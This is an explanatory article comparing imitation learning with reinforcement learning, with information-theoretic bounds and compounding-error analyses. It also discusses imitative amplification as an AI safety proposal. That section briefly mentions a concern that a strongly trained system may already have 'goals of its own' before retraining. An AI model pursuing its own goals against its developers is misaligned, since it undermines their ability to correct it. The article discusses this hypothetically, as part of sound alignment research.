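# Which tasks can AI systems learn efficiently from imitation alone?

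## What does it mean to learn from imitation alone, and why does it matter which tasks allow it?

Imitation learning trains a machine on records of what a person or another machine did. Each record is called a *demonstration*, and training adjusts the learner until it does what the demonstrator did in each recorded situation. In pure imitation this is the only training, so the learner is never rewarded for good results and never finds out by trial and error what works. The main alternative is *reinforcement learning* (RL), in which the system acts, receives a score for how well things went, and shifts towards the behaviour that scored well.

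Engineers have tried imitation on cars, helicopters, robot arms, video games and text, with very uneven success. A language model trained only to continue human writing can hold a conversation, but a robot trained only to copy recordings of people folding boxes will fold some boxes and crush others. The reasons for this difference matter to anyone choosing a training method. They also matter to some AI safety researchers, because one of their proposals, imitative amplification, would build very capable systems by imitation alone. That proposal can only work for tasks that imitation can teach efficiently.

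### One task, taught three ways

Suppose we want a robot to make espresso. An operator steers its arms by remote control to make many drinks, while a computer records the camera images and motor commands at each step. The robot's *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that chooses the next command based on the camera images. The *horizon* is the number of steps in the task, which is in the thousands for a cup of coffee. *Behaviour cloning*, the simplest form of imitation, fits the policy to the recorded pairs of image and command, as with any other labelled dataset.

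Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, write this down for $n$ recordings of $H$ steps each. If $s_{i,t}$ is the situation at step $t$ of recording $i$ and $a_{i,t}$ is what the expert did there, the most basic version of behaviour cloning picks, from the set $\Pi$ of policies the network can express,

$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\min_{\pi \in \Pi} \bigl|\{(i,t) : \pi_t(s_{i,t}) \neq a_{i,t}\}\bigr|.$$

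The expression in vertical bars is the number of recorded steps, out of $nH$, where the policy's action differs from the expert's. The learner chooses the policy with the fewest disagreements. Practitioners often replace this count with the logarithmic loss, which is larger when the policy gave the expert's action less probability. With that change, the formula also describes how a language model trains on text, where the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word).

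The formula does not measure whether the coffee gets made. The user cares about a different quantity, $J(\pi^\star) - J(\hat{\pi})$, which is the gap between the expert's expected total reward and the learner's. The learner never observes this reward. A policy could agree with the operator on 99% of the recorded commands and still drop the cup. The definition also does not require a good expert, and the learner copies whoever made the recordings, including their faults.

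RL addresses the gap directly. The robot makes its own attempts and gets a point for each drink that ends up on the counter, but it is hard to work out which of several thousand commands earned or lost the point. *π\*0.6* (2025), a paper by the robotics company Physical Intelligence about a robot that learned to make espresso, gives an example. If the robot picks up the portafilter (the handled basket that holds the ground coffee) at a bad angle, nothing goes visibly wrong until it tries to fit the basket into the machine and fails.

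The company taught its robot in stages, with recorded demonstrations coming early. The company reports that with demonstrations alone, it is "not hard to get a robot to succeed half of the time" but very hard to get it to succeed every time. An operator then watched the robot run its own policy and took over whenever it went wrong. These takeovers are also demonstrations, but they start from situations the robot's own mistakes created, which the original recordings may not contain. Small copying mistakes tend to lead to such situations, a problem called compounding error. Finally, the robot practised with a reward.

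Language models have the same three options. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* sorts them by whose attempts the learner trains on and how often it gets feedback. Training on someone else's recordings is *off-policy*; training on the learner's own attempts is *on-policy*. *Distillation* means training one model to imitate another, or to imitate some slower process. The company explains the differences with chess, and the analogy carries over well:

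| Training | Whose attempts | Feedback | In chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying recordings | the teacher's | at every step | watching a grandmaster play |
| Coached copying | the learner's | at every step | a teacher grades each of your moves |
| Reward for results | the learner's | once per attempt | playing alone and learning only who won |

Coached copying still counts as imitation, because the learner finds out what the teacher would have done, not whether the attempt succeeded. Thinking Machines Lab runs its coached version on RL software and scores each token, but the score measures only how closely the student agrees with the teacher. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from demonstrations but is not imitation alone, because it infers what reward the expert was pursuing and uses that reward to reproduce the behaviour. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025)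 also puts it in a separate category from behaviour cloning. Anyone claiming that imitation is enough for a task therefore needs to specify whether they mean recordings or coaching, because a task can be learnable from one but not the other.

### Imitation is more common than it looks

Only a small group of researchers, mostly in robotics, call their work "imitation learning", but the practice is more widespread than the label. In *How common is imitation?* (2016), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano called it "a dominant training paradigm". He pointed out that object recognition systems copy the people who labelled the pictures, translation systems copy translators, and transcription systems copy transcribers. The exceptions he gave were RL and game-playing programs, though he noted that a then-recent Go player was trained by copying experts.

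*Foom & Doom 2*, an essay on the difficulty of AI alignment, argues that today's language models get their competence largely from imitation, whereas brains get theirs from reinforcement. How much comes from imitation is debatable, since developers now add reinforcement learning after the imitation stage. That addition is consistent with Christiano's essay, which says the difficulty with scaling up imitation is more that the method may stop working, leading people to replace it or add to it, than that the systems become dangerous.

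### Imitating a human who has help

Learning from imitation alone requires a demonstrator who can do the task, and some tasks have none. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) give the example of choosing between two designs for a city's transit system. A model that copied people's judgements would copy their errors, and training on how transit systems actually turn out would mean waiting about ten years for each data point. Their approach was to let the human demonstrator get help from the model being trained.

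Evan Hubinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defined the version that matters here, *imitative amplification*, in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). Amp(M), the *amplified model*, is the procedure in which a human answers a question with access to a model M. Imitative amplification means repeatedly training M to imitate Amp(M).

One example is the question "Which of these two transit designs is better?" At the start, M produces nonsense, so Amp(M) is effectively a human working alone. That human can answer small questions, such as what a similar line in another city cost or which design has the shorter wait on a given route. Training M to copy those answers produces a model, M1, that answers such questions quickly.

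In the first round, the human uses M1 to help answer questions of medium difficulty. To answer "Which design will cost less to build?", the human asks M1 what comparable projects cost and how this project differs from them, then combines the replies. The human answers questions about capacity and breakdowns the same way. Training on the finished answers produces M2, which can answer the question about building costs without subquestions.

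In round two, the human returns to the original question and uses M2 to find out which design costs less, which is more useful and what might go wrong with each. The human then decides how to weigh a cheaper line against a more reliable one. Christiano and colleagues hoped the model would learn value judgements like this one along with the competence. Training on the result produces M3, which answers the original question directly.

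M3 copies a human consulting M2, which copies a human consulting M1, which copies a human. If each copy were perfect, M3 would answer as a human would after consulting several humans, each of whom had consulted several more. Repeating this forever would produce an infinite tree of people, which Christiano named HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". Hubinger says training would reach HCH only with unlimited data, an unlimited model and unlimited training time, which nobody can attain.

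Short of the limit, the scheme assumes that the human can break a large task into clear smaller parts and can do very small instances of it unaided, as OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) explains. It also requires that the learner can keep up. *A guide to iterated amplification and debate* explains that each training step trains a fast model to reproduce the answers of a system that thinks for far longer. This works only if there is a faster way to reach the same answers. For example, a model trained this way could not match the perfect chess that the HCH tree could play by searching every possible continuation.

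Hubinger insists on imitation for safety reasons, because one can at least reason about a tree of humans. Such reasoning is harder with approval-based amplification, where M learns to produce whatever answers Amp(M) rates highly.

### Hubinger's conjecture

A safe method does little good if it takes so many resources that its users fall behind developers who ignore it. Hubinger distinguishes two parts of this concern. *Training competitiveness* is whether a team with a reasonable lead could use the method without losing that lead. *Performance competitiveness* is whether the finished system can do what people want advanced AI to do. For imitative amplification, performance competitiveness depends on what HCH can do. If some problems need an insight that answering subquestions can't produce, even a perfect copy of HCH will fail at them. Training competitiveness depends on whether imitation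 can get close to HCH with a tolerable amount of resources, which varies by task.

Hubinger conjectures that imitating human language, including embedded images and video, will be competitive for "highly-cognitive tasks such as general-purpose decision-making" but not for other tasks, "such as fine motor control". Hubinger expected to need some techniques for learning more from each example. If the conjecture holds, imitative amplification is training competitive as long as the main economic uses of advanced AI are cognitive.

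The idea first came up as a reply to an objection. Daniel Kokotajlo's post *A dilemma for prosaic AI alignment* supposed that the best AI will come from the best algorithms trained on the best objectives and data. If so, a developer who trains from scratch on a safety scheme's own objective gets a weak system, while one who first trains the strongest possible system and then retrains it may be starting from a system with goals of its own. Hubinger replied that language modelling might be all a developer needs. The safe objective would then be nearly the same as the competitive one, and training on it from scratch would not make the system much weaker.

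The reply gives two reasons: language contains enough structure to supply all the high-level cognition one could want, and what it leaves out will matter little if the main purpose of the first highly advanced system is to help build the second. Hubinger added other reasons in 2020. Training M to imitate Amp(M) is a language-modelling problem, so general progress in language modelling should help with it. The Future of Life Institute's *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment*, an interview from the same year, cites the success of the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 as grounds for optimism. The overview of proposals adds that the competing approach, RL, is inefficient in complex environments because the system must generate its own experience and learns little from each example. If advanced AI needs to be an agent that pursues goals, a model might learn to be one by imitating humans,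 who are already agents.

Of these reasons, only the record of GPT-2 and GPT-3 is evidence about learning, and it concerns ordinary human text, not the answers of a human working with a model. The richness of language is a fact about the data, and it leaves open how efficiently training can extract what the data contain. The claim that the first system's job will be to design the second is a forecast about demand. If it is right, imitation doesn't need to teach motor control, but that doesn't show that imitation works well for any task. Hubinger said in the interview that "we really don't know what the training competitiveness is going to be". The doubts listed there include how to collect enough human data, whether imitation would teach long-term planning, and how much information the learner gets when its only feedback is the probability it assigned to the human's sentences.

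The negative half of the conjecture has even less argument behind it. Fine motor control is described as something one "can't get out of language", which is plausible but ambiguous. Text may simply be the wrong thing to copy, in which case recordings of motor commands would fix the problem, or copying may be a poor way to learn motor control whatever the recordings contain. A sceptical commenter under Kokotajlo's post drew this distinction. The commenter had no strong view on whether language data would be enough, but doubted that maximising the probability of human demonstrations of any sort would be competitive. Hubinger's response to worries of this kind was active learning, in which the training process selects the most informative examples instead of treating all of them alike. Active learning keeps the objective purely imitative, so it does not help if the objective is the problem.

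### What "efficient" can mean

A method can be efficient because it needs few examples, because it needs little computation, or because its examples are cheap to get, and a method that is efficient in one of these ways may not be in the others. Thinking Machines Lab compared ways of raising a small model's score on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems, from 60% to 70%. The model had already copied a stronger model's solutions to 400,000 problems. Extrapolation suggests that reaching 70% by copying more recorded solutions would take about 2 million of them. Coached copying reached 70% with about 77,000 further problems. It used about one-ninth as much computation if the recordings already existed, and about one-thirtieth if the stronger model still had to write them.

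Apart from how hard the tasks are to learn, data for imitation is easier to get in language than in robotics. People had written an enormous amount of text before anyone thought of training on it, whereas someone has to steer a robot arm to produce demonstrations. Imitative amplification loses some of this advantage because it needs the answers of humans consulting the current version of M, which someone must produce during training. Both Hubinger and Christiano et al. propose to save labour by letting a model stand in for the human much of the time, which replaces some of the human work with computation.

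Training competitiveness compares imitation with other ways of training a machine, however we measure the resources used, so it doesn't matter that a child learns to talk from far less language than a model reads. It depends on whether a rival developer could reach the same ability with fewer resources, or reach an ability that imitation never reaches. Hubinger concedes the second possibility, saying that if nothing powerful can be built without RL, it is moot that language modelling is easier. Rivals can also combine the two methods, as Physical Intelligence did when it trained a robot first on demonstrations and then with rewards. The serious competitor to pure imitation is therefore usually imitation followed by RL, so for each task it matters how much a developer gives up by stopping before the RL.

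## How much does a demonstration teach compared with a reward?

Counting bits is one way to estimate how much a developer loses by using imitation alone, without a reward. A *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A demonstration usually contains far more bits than a reward, but the count ignores what the information is about.

### Counting the bits

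If a learner gives an event probability $p$ and the event happens, the surprise is $-\log_2 p$ bits. A certain event has no surprise, and a one-in-a-thousand event has about ten bits. An upper limit on what a policy $\pi$ can learn from a demonstration is the sum of the surprise at each step,

$$I_{\text{demo}} = \sum_{t=1}^{H} -\log_2 \pi(a_t \mid s_t),$$

where $a_t$ is what the expert did in situation $s_t$. Suppose a worked solution to a maths problem is 500 tokens long and the average surprise is half a bit, which means the model typically gave the next token a probability of about 70%. The solution then contains 250 bits.

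Now suppose the model writes its own solution and learns only whether the answer was right. If it succeeds with probability $p$, the average information in the result is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

A pass-or-fail reward gives at most one bit of information per attempt, when the success rate $p$ is one half. At a success rate of 1%, a success gives 6.6 bits, but 99 attempts in 100 fail, and each failure gives only about 0.014 bits because it was predictable. The average is 0.08 bits per attempt, so the demonstration, at about 250 bits, contains roughly 3,000 times as much. At a 50% success rate, the ratio falls to 250.

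The formula gives the same 0.08 bits at a success rate of 99%. A pass-or-fail reward therefore teaches little to a learner that nearly always fails or nearly always succeeds. Such a reward is most informative at a success rate of 50%, which Physical Intelligence could easily reach with demonstrations alone.

A guessing game shows how much more a demonstration can teach than a reward. Someone picks a number from 1 to 100. A player who is told the number gets 6.6 bits of information and doesn't need to guess. A player who hears only "right" or "wrong" after each guess has a 1% chance on the first try and needs about 50 guesses on average, even without repeating any. With "higher" or "lower" as replies, seven guesses would be enough, because each reply could rule out about half the remaining numbers. "Right" or "wrong" teaches less because the reply is nearly always "wrong", which rules out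 only the number just guessed.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker*, a call for community projects, proposed a similar game as a test of RL. A blog post, *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, reports that small neural networks shown the number learned it in two episodes, whatever the range. With a right-or-wrong reward, they needed 19 episodes for 10 possible numbers, 129 for 100 and 599 for 500.

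Another experiment in the post used a reward that grew as the guess got closer. Distance contains more information than right or wrong, yet training took 7,004 episodes with 10 numbers and had not finished after 10,000 episodes with 100 numbers. The post attributes this to the networks getting stuck on guesses that earned partial reward. This is one person's toy experiment, and in an attempt to repeat it with language models, the models mostly failed to train at all. Still, it is a reason not to rank training signals only by how many bits they contain.

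### How little RL needs to store

Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) sketches a proof of the one-bit limit for policy-gradient methods, a family of RL algorithms common in language-model training. After each attempt, the algorithm works out the change $S$ to the model's parameters that would make the attempt more likely. It multiplies $S$ by the *advantage* $A$, a number for how much better the attempt scored than expected. The model produced the attempt itself, so $S$ contains nothing new about which behaviour earns reward. All of that information has to come through $A$. If $G = S \cdot A$ is the update and $R$ is the unknown reward function, then

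$$I(G; R \mid \text{history}) \le H(A) \lesssim \log_2 B,$$

where $B$ is the number of different values $A$ can take. The left side is the information the update provides about the reward function. The limit doesn't depend on the size of the model or the length of the attempt. The company notes that it may not hold for other kinds of RL, such as those that also train the learner to predict what it will observe.

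In one of the company's experiments, a model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 maths problems. At one bit per attempt, the run supplied at most 320,000 bits. The company estimates that typical training text carries around one bit of surprise per token, so about 640 worked solutions of 500 tokens each would contain as much information.

If RL supplies so little information, a model should need little room to store it. The company tested this with *LoRA*, a technique that freezes a model and trains a small set of added parameters, called an adapter. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the smallest standard adapter has about 3 million. RL with that adapter did as well as RL on the full model. When the company trained adapters to copy text instead, the small ones fell behind as the dataset grew.

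*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reports training a 7-billion-parameter model on school-level word problems by adjusting only 13 numbers, 26 bytes in all. Before this training, the model scored 76%. Reinforcement learning (RL) raised that to 91%, while copying worked solutions raised it to 83%. With 120 numbers, RL reached 95% and copying 84%.

Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and that training changed its style, for instance by making it write longer answers. The result therefore doesn't show that 26 bytes can hold the ability to do arithmetic. They also say this family of models may have seen similar problems before, and a model from another family barely improved when they trained fewer than five numbers. Elsewhere the paper lists the same model at 88% on these problems before training. If that figure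 is right, RL improved the score by much less.

A small final change can also be hard to find. The investment firm Bridgewater (2026) reports that RL often gives poor results when few parameters are trainable, because the reward is sparse. Its method runs RL without that limit, then compresses the result to a few kilobytes by coached copying.

In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord applied the bit count to the largest models. Picking one token from a typical vocabulary takes about 16 bits. Knowing how common each token is cuts this to 11, and for most of training, context cuts it further, to perhaps 3. In RL on long reasoning problems, a model may write more than 10,000 tokens to get one bit of information. For software tasks that take a person an hour or two, Ord guessed the figure was a million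 tokens. He therefore expected RL to produce deep skill in the tasks developers choose and less of the broad, unplanned ability that came from copying text.

### What the bits are about

RL clearly works, which is not what you would expect from the numbers above. One reason for the discrepancy is that the comparison mixes two kinds of information. The bits in a reward concern what counts as success, while those in a demonstration concern everything the demonstrator did, including whether a solution begins with "First" or "To start". Ord similarly concedes that success or failure is nearly always relevant to a task, whereas the exact wording of a hasty internet comment is worth very little.

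Morris and colleagues explain how RL separates the features of an answer that help from those that don't matter. The model answers the same question several times, in ways that differ in many respects. Features that help tend to appear in the rewarded answers. Features that don't matter appear about equally in rewarded and unrewarded answers, so their effects cancel over many attempts. A single demonstration offers no such comparison, so the learner has to treat every token as worth copying.

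Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, trained the same kind of adapter on three-digit addition, once by copying answers and once by RL, and counted how many bits about the particular training examples each adapter had stored. At equal accuracy, the adapter trained by copying had stored about three times as many bits as the one trained by RL, though it didn't need the extra bits to do the addition.

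The same team also hid random numbers in some of the training answers. Imitation stored 92% of the information in two-digit numbers and 60% in eight-digit ones. RL stored none, because the model almost never produced a hidden number by chance and so never earned a reward for one. Imitation's ability to store such details helps when a chemistry task requires the boiling point of ethanol, but it is a drawback when the training answers contain a customer's phone number.

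A demonstration usually provides more relevant bits than a reward, even when most of its bits are irrelevant. In the worked example, a reward at a 1% success rate would match the demonstration only if fewer than one in 3,000 of the demonstration's bits were relevant. At a 50% success rate, the threshold is one in 250. Irrelevant bits also do harm that this calculation leaves out, because they use up storage and pull the model towards unhelpful habits.

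The other reason RL works is that it usually starts from a model that imitation has already made fairly good. Thinking Machines Lab points out that if the starting policy never earns a reward, the advantage never varies and the model learns nothing. RL's few bits can improve a model a lot when it only has to choose among things it can already do, but they would not be enough to teach it English.

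### Two experiments with opposite results

If this account is right, demonstrations should clearly teach more than rewards when the answer has few irrelevant details and the model rarely finds it alone. Sagtani and Garg (2026) tested such a task in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*. A 3-billion-parameter model had to diagnose faults in AI training jobs and reply in a fixed format with the fault, some computed quantities and the corrected settings. A program scored each reply from 0 to 1, with partial credit.

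The untrained model averaged 0.31 on the hard test set. Training it to copy 1,200 correct answers raised its average to 0.828, while 60 steps of reinforcement learning on the untrained model raised it to 0.325. Reinforcement learning after copying gave 0.830.

The small gain from that last stage fits the formula for $H(p)$. The RL algorithm compares several answers to the same question, so it learns nothing when they all get the same score. After copying, three separate attempts scored exactly the same on 95 of the 160 hard tasks where the model still lost marks. The experiment used only one model and one short RL run, and longer RL might do better. Its demonstrations were also perfect, because a program generated them.

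Gu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should SFT Learn?*, got a very different result on competition maths. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model, already trained heavily on mathematics, initially answered 16.5% of test problems correctly on average and solved 52% at least once in 16 tries. Training it to copy 30,000 written solutions lowered the average to 13.8%. RL with the same algorithm family that Sagtani and Garg used raised it to 28.0%.

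Here the model could already find many right answers, so there were correct attempts to reward. The written solutions also contained much more than the answer, including another author's style and order of steps, and copying those can disrupt methods that already work. The two experiments differ in too many ways to prove this explanation, but it accounts for both results, while a simple bit count accounts only for the first.

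### Can imitation concentrate on what matters?

Besides active learning, Hubinger suggested that a developer could give some examples more weight in the loss, in answer to the complaint that imitation treats all data alike. Hubinger added that a perfect score would still guarantee a perfect copy of the human.

Gu and colleagues show how much weighting can do. For each token in a demonstration, they ask a frozen copy of the model for two probabilities: $p_0$, with the problem statement in view, and $p_0^-$, with the problem removed but the earlier part of the solution still there. The token's score is

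$$c = \frac{\log p_0 - \log p_0^-}{-\log p_0^-},$$

clipped to lie between 0 and 1. It is the share of the token's surprise that the problem explains. Suppose the next token is "7". If its probability is one in a thousand without the problem and one half with it, the score is 0.9. A word like "therefore" may be just as likely either way, in which case it scores 0 and the model doesn't train on it.

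With this weighting, the model that plain copying had made worse reached 31.5%, compared with 28.0% for RL and 30.5% for a stronger RL variant. In a separate comparison, training on 1,000 weighted demonstrations gave 28.9%, more than plain copying and three other weighting schemes achieved with 100,000. The gain on programming was smaller, from 32.8% with plain copying to 35.4% with weighting.

The method is better at getting a model to do what it can nearly do already than at teaching it something new. A token's final weight also depends on how likely the current model is to produce it, so a token with a probability of one in a thousand gets a weight below 0.03 even if its score is perfect, although such unlikely tokens contain the most bits. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 demonstrations also changed the results very little, as one would expect if the extra examples mostly repeated the same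 small adjustment to the model.

This kind of weighting also loses Hubinger's guarantee. Suppose a human answers a certain question "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30%. Giving the whole question triple weight changes nothing about the best copy, which still says "yes" 70% of the time. Giving triple weight only to the "no" answers does change it, because the loss is now lowest when

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto w(a)\, p(a \mid s),$$

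where $p$ is the human's probability of each answer and $w$ its weight. The best policy then says "no" 56% of the time. Gu et al.'s weights depend on which token the demonstrator chose, so they are of this kind. Hubinger's guarantee covers weights that depend only on the question, and those can't separate the relevant parts of an answer from the rest.

Active learning has the same limitation, since it chooses the questions but doesn't change the answers. It suits imitative amplification in one respect, because the human answers new questions throughout training and the developer can choose them. The usual rule is to pick the questions the model is least certain about. But a model can be uncertain because it doesn't know the answer or because there are several good ways to phrase it, and asking the human is worthwhile only in the first case.

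Christiano argued in Arbital's *Efficient feedback* that imitation discards most of a task's structure by giving "all answers unlike the human answer a payoff of 0". If the human wrote "large", a model that wrote "big" does as badly as one that wrote "seven". Imitation also never teaches a model to say it doesn't know an answer that the human would have known, or to give a partial answer when it can't give a full one.

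Christiano proposed instead that people score the model's own answers. Scoring takes a lot of human work, and the developer needs new scores as the model changes, so the essay suggests training a second model to predict them. Christiano, Leike and colleagues did this for Atari games and simulated robots in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, with human feedback on less than 1% of the learner's interactions. They also tried active learning, with results that *Active Reward Modelling for Agent Alignment* (2019), a master's dissertation, describes as mixed. Learned scores directly address Christiano's complaint, but a system trained on them no longer learns from imitation alone.

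### When a dense signal is a useful one

Demonstrations have the clearest advantage over rewards when the learner seldom succeeds by itself and most of what it fails to predict in a demonstration affects the result. Facts, fixed formats and short decisions fit this description. The advantage shrinks as the learner improves, because some of its own attempts start to succeed and what it still fails to predict in the demonstrations is increasingly a matter of style. No one has worked out exactly when rewards begin to teach more. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a survey of open problems, includes among its basic unanswered questions when pass-or-fail rewards are enough.

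In imitative amplification, the designers have some control over how much a demonstration teaches, because they decide what the human writes down. If the human records only which transit design is better, almost every token matters, but the model sees none of the reasoning. If the human also writes out the reasoning, the model can learn from it, but it also learns to copy more details that don't matter.

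## When do an imitator's small mistakes grow into large ones?

Recordings show what to do in the situations the demonstrator reached, but a learner acting alone will eventually reach others. If a robot copying its operator makes a mistake on one step in a thousand, its chance of getting through 1,000 steps without a mistake is $0.999^{1000}$, or 37%, so 63% of its 1,000-step runs contain at least one.

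How much harm a small mistake does depends on whether the robot can recover. If it knocks the coffee cup slightly askew and then straightens it, the coffee arrives a moment late. But if every cup in the recordings stood straight, training didn't determine what the robot should do with a crooked one. Its next command may push the cup further askew, into a situation even less like the recordings, which is how errors compound.

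### The cost of never recovering

Give the robot one point for each step it performs properly, and let $\varepsilon$ be its chance of slipping at each step while it is still in familiar situations. If it never recovers, a slip at step $t$ costs all the points from then on, so

$$\text{expected loss} \le \sum_{t=1}^{H} \varepsilon\,(H - t + 1) = \frac{\varepsilon H(H+1)}{2}.$$

The loss grows with the square of the horizon $H$, because a longer run has more chances for mistakes and each mistake can lose more points. At a rate of one mistake per 10,000 steps, the robot loses about half a point in a 100-step run and about 48 points in a 1,000-step run. If it could always recover within five steps, it would lose at most half a point even in the longer run.

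Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved a general version in 2010. As Foster and colleagues restate it,

$$J(\pi^\star) - J(\hat\pi) \lesssim R\,H \cdot L(\hat\pi),$$

where $L(\hat\pi)$ is the share of steps on which the learner disagrees with the expert in situations the expert reaches, $R$ is the largest total reward a run can earn, and $\lesssim$ hides a constant. With one point per step, $R = H$ and the bound is quadratic. Ross and Bagnell also found a problem with only three possible situations in which plain copying really does this badly. In the standard analysis, $L$ falls in proportion to the number of demonstrations, so a task ten times as long would need a hundred times as many demonstrations for the same expected loss.

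### A teacher who watches the learner

Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon proposed a remedy called *DAgger* ("dataset aggregation") in 2011. The learner first trains on ordinary recordings and then attempts the task. The expert supplies the action they would have taken in each situation the learner reaches. The developer adds these answers to the training data, retrains the learner and repeats the process. DAgger is a form of coached copying, and its data include crooked cups because the learner knocks them askew.

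How much this helps depends on how bad one mistake can be when the expert takes over straight afterwards. Let $Q^\star(s,a)$ be the expected reward from taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and then letting the expert finish. The *recoverability parameter* is the largest possible loss from a single wrong action,

$$\mu = \max_{s,a}\,\bigl[\,Q^\star(s, \pi^\star(s)) - Q^\star(s,a)\,\bigr].$$

DAgger's guarantee replaces $R$ with $\mu$, so the loss is at most proportional to $\mu H$. If the expert can repair any mistake in five steps, $\mu$ is about 5 and the bound grows linearly with the horizon $H$. But if the robot can smash the cup on its first move, $\mu$ may be as large as $H$. The bound is then quadratic again, because the expert can't show the robot how to recover from a smashed cup.

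### Why a longer task need not take more demonstrations

Foster and colleagues showed that much of the penalty that the quadratic bound implies for plain copying on long tasks disappears when the actions are discrete. Discrete actions are ones the learner chooses from a list, such as tokens or the buttons on a game controller.

They analysed behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss. Suppose the expert always takes the same action in the same situation, and the set $\Pi$ of policies the learner can express contains the expert's policy. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

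$$J(\pi^\star) - J(\hat\pi) \le 8R \cdot \frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of demonstrations and $|\Pi|$ the number of policies in the set. The horizon $H$ doesn't appear. With a million candidate policies and 95% confidence, 14,000 demonstrations would guarantee a loss of at most 1% of the maximum reward, whether the task takes ten steps or ten thousand. A neural network can express far more than a million policies, so theorists replace the count with other measures of complexity, but the principle is the same.

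The proof counts runs that contain a mistake instead of counting mistaken steps. If the learner and the expert start from the same situation and face the same random outcomes, they go through exactly the same situations until they first disagree. The chance that the learner departs from the expert somewhere in its own run therefore equals the chance that it disagrees with the expert somewhere along an expert's run, which we can measure from recordings. Once they disagree, the proof assumes the worst case, in which the whole reward $R$ is lost, so it doesn't matter how the error spreads.

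This is consistent with the 63% calculation, which kept the slip rate fixed. Longer demonstrations give the learner more steps to learn from. If each demonstration is ten times as long and the same rule governs every step, the learner can cut its slip rate to about a tenth, so the share of runs with a slip stays about the same.

However, recording a run ten times as long usually takes ten times the work, so total labour still grows. The theorem also assumes that the expert's rule stays just as simple as the task gets longer. A learner that needed a separate rule for every step would have more to learn in a longer task, and with one point per step the quadratic penalty would return. DAgger can help in that case. But Foster and colleagues proved that when one rule serves for all steps, no method, even one with a coach, can improve on the dependence on $H$ for every set of policies.

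A coach can still help in ways unrelated to the horizon. In one of their examples, the expert's opening move follows a very complicated rule, but a bad opening is easy to fix on the next move. A learner with only recordings has to learn that rule, whereas DAgger can skip it and learn the fix.

The hardest assumption to satisfy is that the learner can represent the expert exactly. When it can't, which is called misspecification, the learner keeps making some mistakes no matter how many demonstrations it gets, and the horizon can again affect how far it falls short of the expert.

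The team tested the theorem on an Atari shooting game, training imitators on runs of 50 to 500 steps. Total reward was on the same scale at every length. The gap between imitator and expert shrank somewhat as the runs got longer, perhaps because longer runs contained more data.

### Must text generators drift into error?

People often apply the slip calculation to language models. If each token has a chance $e$ of being wrong, an answer of $N$ tokens is entirely right with probability $(1-e)^N$. This probability falls towards zero as answers get longer, so they conclude that models that write one token at a time must drift into error.

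The arithmetic is correct if $e$ is fixed, mistakes are independent and the model can't correct them later. But more demonstrations can lower $e$. Much like the learner in the theorem, language models choose from a finite vocabulary, train with the logarithmic loss and use the same network for every token. If such a learner can represent the writer it copies, enough demonstrations of a given length can make the chance of any mistake in the answer as small as the developer likes.

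Human writers differ from the theorem's expert in one respect, since they don't always continue the same text the same way. For experts who make random choices, Foster and colleagues proved a weaker bound,

$$J(\pi^\star) - J(\hat\pi) \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2 \log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}} + R\log n \cdot \frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

Here $\sigma^2$ measures how much the expert's random choices change the expected reward. It is never more than $R^2$, so the bound still doesn't grow with the length of the answer if the total reward has a fixed range. Learning is slower, though, because once the square-root term dominates, halving the loss takes four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. A writer who picks "big" or "large" at random adds nothing to $\sigma^2$ if the choice doesn't affect the reward. The $(1-e)^N$ argument doesn't exclude such harmless differences unless $e$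 counts only tokens that do harm.

Drift can still happen. Foster and colleagues trained a small language model to complete strings made of three kinds of brackets, closing each bracket in the right order. With the number of demonstrations held fixed, the imitator produced more invalid strings as the required completions got longer. The researchers attribute this to longer strings needing a more complex rule. As evidence, they found that a rough measure of complexity, based on the size of the expert network's weights, rose with length.

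A long mathematical proof may resemble the bracket task more than the Atari game, because its later steps depend on more of what came before. The theorem also doesn't cover a model that trained on short answers and has to write long ones. The popular argument therefore doesn't prove that text generators *must* drift, but researchers still have to measure whether a particular model does.

### Actions that no learner can copy exactly

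The error bounds for imitating discrete actions, such as tokens, depend on making the learner's rate of disagreement with the expert small. This is a problem for continuous actions, such as motor commands, because a learner that outputs 3.2713 when the expert outputs 3.2714 has technically made a mistake. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) illustrates this with a simple curve-fitting problem. From $n$ points on an unknown curve of limited steepness, a learner can estimate the curve to within about $1/n$. Yet in the worst case it will essentially never match the exact value at a new point, so its rate of disagreement is 100% however large $n$ gets.

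With continuous actions, then, the learner makes a tiny mistake at every step, and the useful question is whether the mistakes grow. One might hope that they don't in a *stable* system, where the effects of a disturbance die away. Simchowitz and colleagues use a strong version of stability. Run the system twice, from starting states $x_1$ and $x_1'$ with commands $u_k$ and $u_k'$. The two runs must satisfy

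$$\|x_{t+1} - x_{t+1}'\| \le C\rho^{t}\,\|x_1 - x_1'\| + \sum_{k=1}^{t} C\rho^{\,t-k}\,\|u_k - u_k'\|,$$

for some constant $C$ and some $\rho$ below 1. Each difference between the runs fades by the factor $\rho$ at every step, like the swing of a pendulum in oil.

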